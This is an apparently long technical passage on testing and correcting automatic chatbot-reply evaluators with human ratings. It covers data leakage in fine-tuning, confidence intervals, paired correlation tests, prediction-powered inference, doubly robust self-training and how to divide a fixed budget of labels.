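The researchers also fine-tuned PoE on a few human ratings from each of their 16 datasets. In the largest version, they sampled 40% of each dataset, trained on half of the sample and used the other half to decide when to stop. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.481 to 0.602. However, they computed this correlation on the full dataset, including the 20% of ratings used for training and the 20% used to decide when to stop.

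Memorisation could explain most of this gain. If the evaluator had memorised the training fifth perfectly and improved on nothing else, its correlation would be roughly

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.48 ≈ 0.58.

(This treats the correlation as an average over the two groups, which is about right if ratings and scores have the same mean and spread in both.) On ConTurE, though, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.63, and memorisation alone would have raised it only to about 0.48. The evaluator probably learned something there that carried over to other replies, but this test doesn't show how much.

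A clean test needs the human-labeled data split into three parts: one for fine-tuning, one for deciding when to stop and one for the final score. The developer should split the data by conversation, so that replies to the same context stay in the same part, and should use only the final part to score the evaluator before and after fine-tuning. If the evaluator is meant for new chatbots, the final part should contain only replies from chatbots that do not appear in the other two. For a dataset of 300 replies, cross-validation wastes less data. The developer splits the conversations into five groups and scores each group with an evaluator trained and tuned on the other four.

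### How many rated replies does a test need?

The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation ρ is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n replies. The full *MDD-Eval* student had a correlation of 0.374 on the 300 replies from empathetic chat. That gives a z of 0.393, with a margin of 1.96/√297, or 0.114, on either side. Converted back, the 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 0.47. Larger test sets would narrow it like this:

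| Rated replies | 95% interval around 0.374 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 to 0.53 |
| 300 | 0.27 to 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 to 0.43 |
| 5,000 | 0.35 to 0.40 |

A developer needs about four times as many ratings to halve the interval. The true intervals are somewhat wider, because the formula slightly understates the uncertainty of Spearman correlations and treats replies to the same context as unrelated. Three of PoE's 16 datasets have only 300 replies.

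### Comparing two evaluators

Two evaluators can differ in quality even when the confidence intervals for their correlations with human labels overlap. When both score the same replies, an unusually easy or hard sample shifts both correlations in the same direction, so much of the shift cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A paired test accounts for this.

Zhang and colleagues used Williams' test, which works for correlations. If r₁ and r₂ are the two evaluators' correlations with human ratings and r₁₂ is the correlation between their scores, then

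t = (r₁ − r₂) √[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2R(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³)],

where r̄ is the average of r₁ and r₂, and R = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. With a few hundred replies, a t beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose two evaluators' scores on 300 replies correlate with human labels at 0.44 and 0.38. The confidence intervals, 0.34 to 0.53 and 0.28 to 0.47, overlap heavily. If the evaluators' scores correlate at 0.9 with each other, a paired test gives t = 2.6 and the difference is significant. If they correlate at only 0.5, t is 1.2 and the difference could easily be chance. A student's scores usually resemble its teacher's, so a paired test can detect fairly small differences in how well the two match human labels.

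### Ranking replies and ranking chatbots

A developer comparing two chatbots needs accurate averages more than accurate scores for single replies. Random errors mostly cancel over thousands of replies, so an evaluator can rank single replies poorly and still put the chatbots in the right order. But a bias towards one chatbot stays in the average. If people rate two chatbots 3.9 and 3.7 on average, and the evaluator overrates the second one's replies by 0.3, it will put the second chatbot first.

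*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates such a case with two versions of a writing tool. The second version is truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but it writes shorter texts, and the LLM judge gives longer texts higher scores. Over 60 texts per version, the judge's scores showed almost no difference between the two (−0.08 points). Yet a routine check against human scores looked reassuring, with an agreement of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

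In Arawjo's larger simulations, high agreement did not prevent false findings either. For five-point ratings, uncorrected judge scores produced the most false differences between equally good systems when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but at an agreement of 0.81, about 37% of tests still found a difference that did not exist, instead of the intended 5%.

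Estimating a correlation across chatbots precisely also requires many chatbots. ConTurE has ten, and a correlation of 0.8 across ten chatbots has a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.95.

Developers should report results for each domain and each round of self-training, because an average can hide a decline, as it did on half of *MDD-Eval*'s benchmarks. They can collect human ratings once for a fixed set of replies and compare every round on that set with a paired test, as long as no evaluator trains on it. If they also use these scores to pick the best round, they need to test the chosen evaluator again on new replies, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

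### Prediction-powered inference

Human ratings can correct an evaluator's average as well as test it. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, adds two numbers:

corrected mean = (evaluator's mean on many replies) + (mean of human rating minus evaluator's score on a few).

Suppose an evaluator gives 10,000 chatbot replies an average score of 3.9. People rate a random 200 of these replies, and their ratings average 0.4 lower than the evaluator's scores for the same replies. The corrected average is 3.9 − 0.4 = 3.5.

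The precision depends mainly on how much the gap varies from reply to reply. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the evaluator's scores have one of 1.0, the standard error is

√(0.8²/200 + 1.0²/10,000) ≈ 0.06.

If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 200 ratings alone would give a standard error of 1.2/√200, or about 0.085. Matching the precision of the corrected estimate would take around 440 human ratings. The size of the evaluator's average bias doesn't affect that precision. An evaluator that scored every reply exactly 0.4 too high would be nearly perfect for this purpose, because a few human ratings would be enough to measure the whole error.

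The numbers in this example are generous, because they imply a correlation of 0.75 between the evaluator and people. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human ratings a corrected sample is worth:

effective ratings = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where n replies out of N have human ratings. PoE's average correlation of 0.479 would make 200 ratings out of 10,000 worth about 258. (The formula for means uses Pearson correlation, so this is approximate.) Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which is a correlation of about 0.63, and considers a judge not worth using below 0.2, a correlation of about 0.45. PoE is barely above the lower limit on average, and its 0.354 on ConTurE is below it.

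With a weak evaluator, the corrected estimate can be noisier than one based on the human ratings alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the evaluator's scores by a weight λ between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. At 0 the estimate uses only the human ratings, and at 1 it is the original method. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo et al., 2025) tested both versions on language models that simulated people's answers to three survey questions. Averaged over the questions, the uncorrected estimates were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. With 100 human answers and a tuned weight, the error fell to between 3% and 5%. At full weight, however, precision was as low as if a third or more of the human answers had been discarded. The tuned weight removed the models' bias, but it added only as much precision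 as collecting 1% to 7% more human answers would have, so it saved very little human work.

In Arawjo's writing example, a correction based on 15 human-scored texts per version estimated the difference at 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32, close to the true 1.5. Arawjo advises using at least 30 human labels per system and never fewer than 15. The developer also has to tune the judge on data other than the human-scored texts. Even rewording a prompt after looking at the judge's mistakes on those texts would make the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores look smaller than it is.

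*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares this method with an older one that corrects for measurement error. Suppose an evaluator approves 70% of a chatbot's replies, and ratings show that it approves 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. If g is the share of good replies, then 0.9g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.7, so g is two thirds. The correction works for a new chatbot only if both approval rates stay the same. Training a chatbot on the evaluator's scores could raise the approval rate for bad replies, as happened in Zhou's mathematics experiments.

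Both methods make the average accurate but leave the evaluator unchanged. It still ranks individual replies as badly as before, and a chatbot trained on its scores would still learn its errors.

### Doubly robust self-training

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, apply the same correction to the training loss. Let ℓ(x, label) be the student's loss on example x, f(x) the teacher's label and y the human label. With m unrated and n rated examples, the loss is

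Human ratings can correct the loss used to train an evaluator on machine-generated ratings. Suppose n examples have human ratings y, m examples have none, and an existing evaluator f predicts a rating f(x) for every example x. The corrected loss is L = 1/(m + n) Σ_all ℓ(x, f(x)) − 1/n Σ_rated ℓ(x, f(x)) + 1/n Σ_rated ℓ(x, y), where ℓ(x, r) is the new evaluator's loss on x when r is treated as the correct rating. The first term is the average loss against the predicted ratings over all examples. The other two terms adjust it by the difference, on the rated examples, between the average loss against the human ratings and the average loss against the predicted ones. If the predictions match the human ratings, this adjustment is zero.

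Ordinary self-training uses the same formula with 1/(m + n) in front of all three sums, so it replaces the teacher's label wherever a human one exists. With 720 human labels and 600,000 pseudo-labels, the human labels account for only 0.12% of the loss. The doubly robust version uses the human labels to estimate how far the teacher's labels distort the loss, then subtracts that distortion across the whole dataset.

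If the student learns only the chatbot's average rating, the doubly robust loss reproduces prediction-powered inference. With the figures from the earlier example and a mean human rating of 3.5 on the rated replies, ordinary self-training would learn an average of 3.89, and the doubly robust version would learn 3.5.

The correction can also remove systematic errors. The teacher in the earlier example labels only 20% of short correct answers as good. If people label all of them as good and the rated sample is representative, the student's target for these answers becomes 0.20 − 0.20 + 1.00 = 1.00.

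Zhu and colleagues prove that as both sets of data grow, the best possible parameters become a stationary point of the loss, where its gradient is zero, however bad the teacher is. Ordinary self-training can stay wrong no matter how much data it gets. A good teacher makes the estimate more precise, and if its labels are perfect, the method is as precise as if people had labelled all m + n examples. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a large network will find that point, and it provides little information about small samples.

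Zhu and colleagues found that training on this loss directly could be unstable. The short answers illustrate one possible reason. If the rated sample contains 25 of them and the teacher happened to label only three as good, the target becomes 0.20 − 0.12 + 1.00 = 1.08. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the student cannot reach this target, and the loss falls without limit as the student becomes more certain. The researchers therefore multiply the correction by a factor that grows from 0 to 1 during training. On photographs from 100 classes with 30% of the labels, accuracy was 28.0% with ordinary self-training, 28.4% with the full correction from the start and 30.9% with the gradual correction.

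The method did not always help. These are detection scores for objects in driving scenes (higher is better), with two confidence thresholds for the teacher's labels:

| Share of human labels | Threshold | Ordinary self-training | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| 1/16 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| 1/4 | 0.3 | 28.4 | 27.5 |
| 1/24 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| 1/16 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 8.1 |

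The gain disappeared when there were more human labels, and the stricter threshold made the method much worse than ordinary self-training. Dialogue evaluators could have the same problem with thresholds, because *MDD-Eval* and PoE both filtered their pseudo-labels by confidence. The theory assumes that the teacher labels every example, which is no longer true after filtering. Zhu and colleagues tested the method only on images and driving data, so its value for evaluators is unknown.

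### When the rated replies are not a random sample

Both corrections assume that the teacher makes the same errors on rated and unrated replies. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are everyday chat, which the evaluator overrates by 0.1, and half are technical support, which it overrates by 0.7. The correction should be 0.4. If all the rated replies come from everyday chat, the correction will be 0.1 and the estimate will be 3.8 instead of 3.5, with a narrow interval centered on 3.8.

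Weighting can correct for an uneven sample. If 150 of 200 rated replies are everyday chat and 50 are technical support, the plain average gap is 0.25. The developer multiplies each gap by the domain's share among all replies divided by its share among the rated ones. The weights are then 0.5/0.75 for chat and 0.5/0.25 for support, and the weighted average is 0.4 again. Zhu and colleagues include such weights in a second version of their loss. Their formula divides by this ratio, evidently by mistake, since their proof multiplies by it. That version of the loss is correct on average if either the weights or the teacher's losses are right. Weighting cannot correct for a domain that has no rated replies.

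This rules out the most convenient labels for *MDD-Eval*, which are those in DailyDialog++. That dataset is everyday chat written by people, so it can't reveal the teacher's errors on chatbot replies about other subjects. The teacher also trained on these labels, so it would make fewer mistakes on them than on new ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend training the teacher on one half of the labels and using the other half for the correction.

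Using early results to choose which replies people judge next creates a similar problem. For example, a developer might ask people for more comparisons between two chatbots because they seem closely matched. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most earlier methods assume that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on people's previous answers. The paper's method gives valid rankings even when it does.

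### Dividing a fixed number of labels

Every label used for training is one fewer for checking. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, work out the best division for estimating an average. If s of n labels go to training and the rest to prediction-powered inference, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(a s^(−α) + b) / (n − s).

The numerator is the variance of the model's errors, which falls as training data grows but never below b. The denominator shrinks with every label used for training. Ye and colleagues fitted the constants on wine reviews, with a model that predicted critics' ratings from the text. For 10,000 labels, the best share for training was 10.3% by the formula and 10% in their experiments, though anything from 5% to 20% worked nearly as well. The same fitted curve gives about 14% for 1,000 labels. With this division, they needed about half as many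 labels as they would have with a plain average of human ratings.

Training helps only if the evaluator explains a larger share of the variance in human ratings than the share of labels used to train it. An evaluator with PoE's average correlation explains at most about 23% of that variance, so using 30% of the labels to reach that level would be worse than averaging all the human ratings. Krsteski and colleagues also found that most of the human answers should be used for correction.

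These results apply to estimating an average. A developer who wants an evaluator for ranking replies or training a chatbot has more reason to use labels to train the evaluator, though the benefit of extra labels can shrink quickly there too. The RoBERTa evaluator of 2020 did almost as well with 100 rated replies as with 720. With 1,000 ratings, a developer could reasonably use 200 for training, 100 for choosing thresholds and stopping points, and 700 for the final check. If the 700 are a random sample of the replies to be judged, the developer can use them both to correct the average and to measure a correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.06. If they are split evenly across five domains, however, each domain's correlation would be uncertain by about 0.12.

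The labels for checking can be spread unevenly over domains. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) recommends giving each question labels in proportion to the square root of how difficult the model's errors on it are to correct, so a question that is four times as difficult gets twice as many labels. The model's accuracy is the wrong guide to this difficulty, because a large but constant error takes few labels to correct.

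Developers must also decide how many people rate each reply. If the raters are careful, 600 replies with one rating each give a better estimate of an average than 200 with three each. But repeated ratings make careless work easier to find. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three people rate every answer, removed annotators who repeatedly failed attention checks, and had a more experienced team rate 210 answers again. The original ratings were right 91% of the time by that team's standard.
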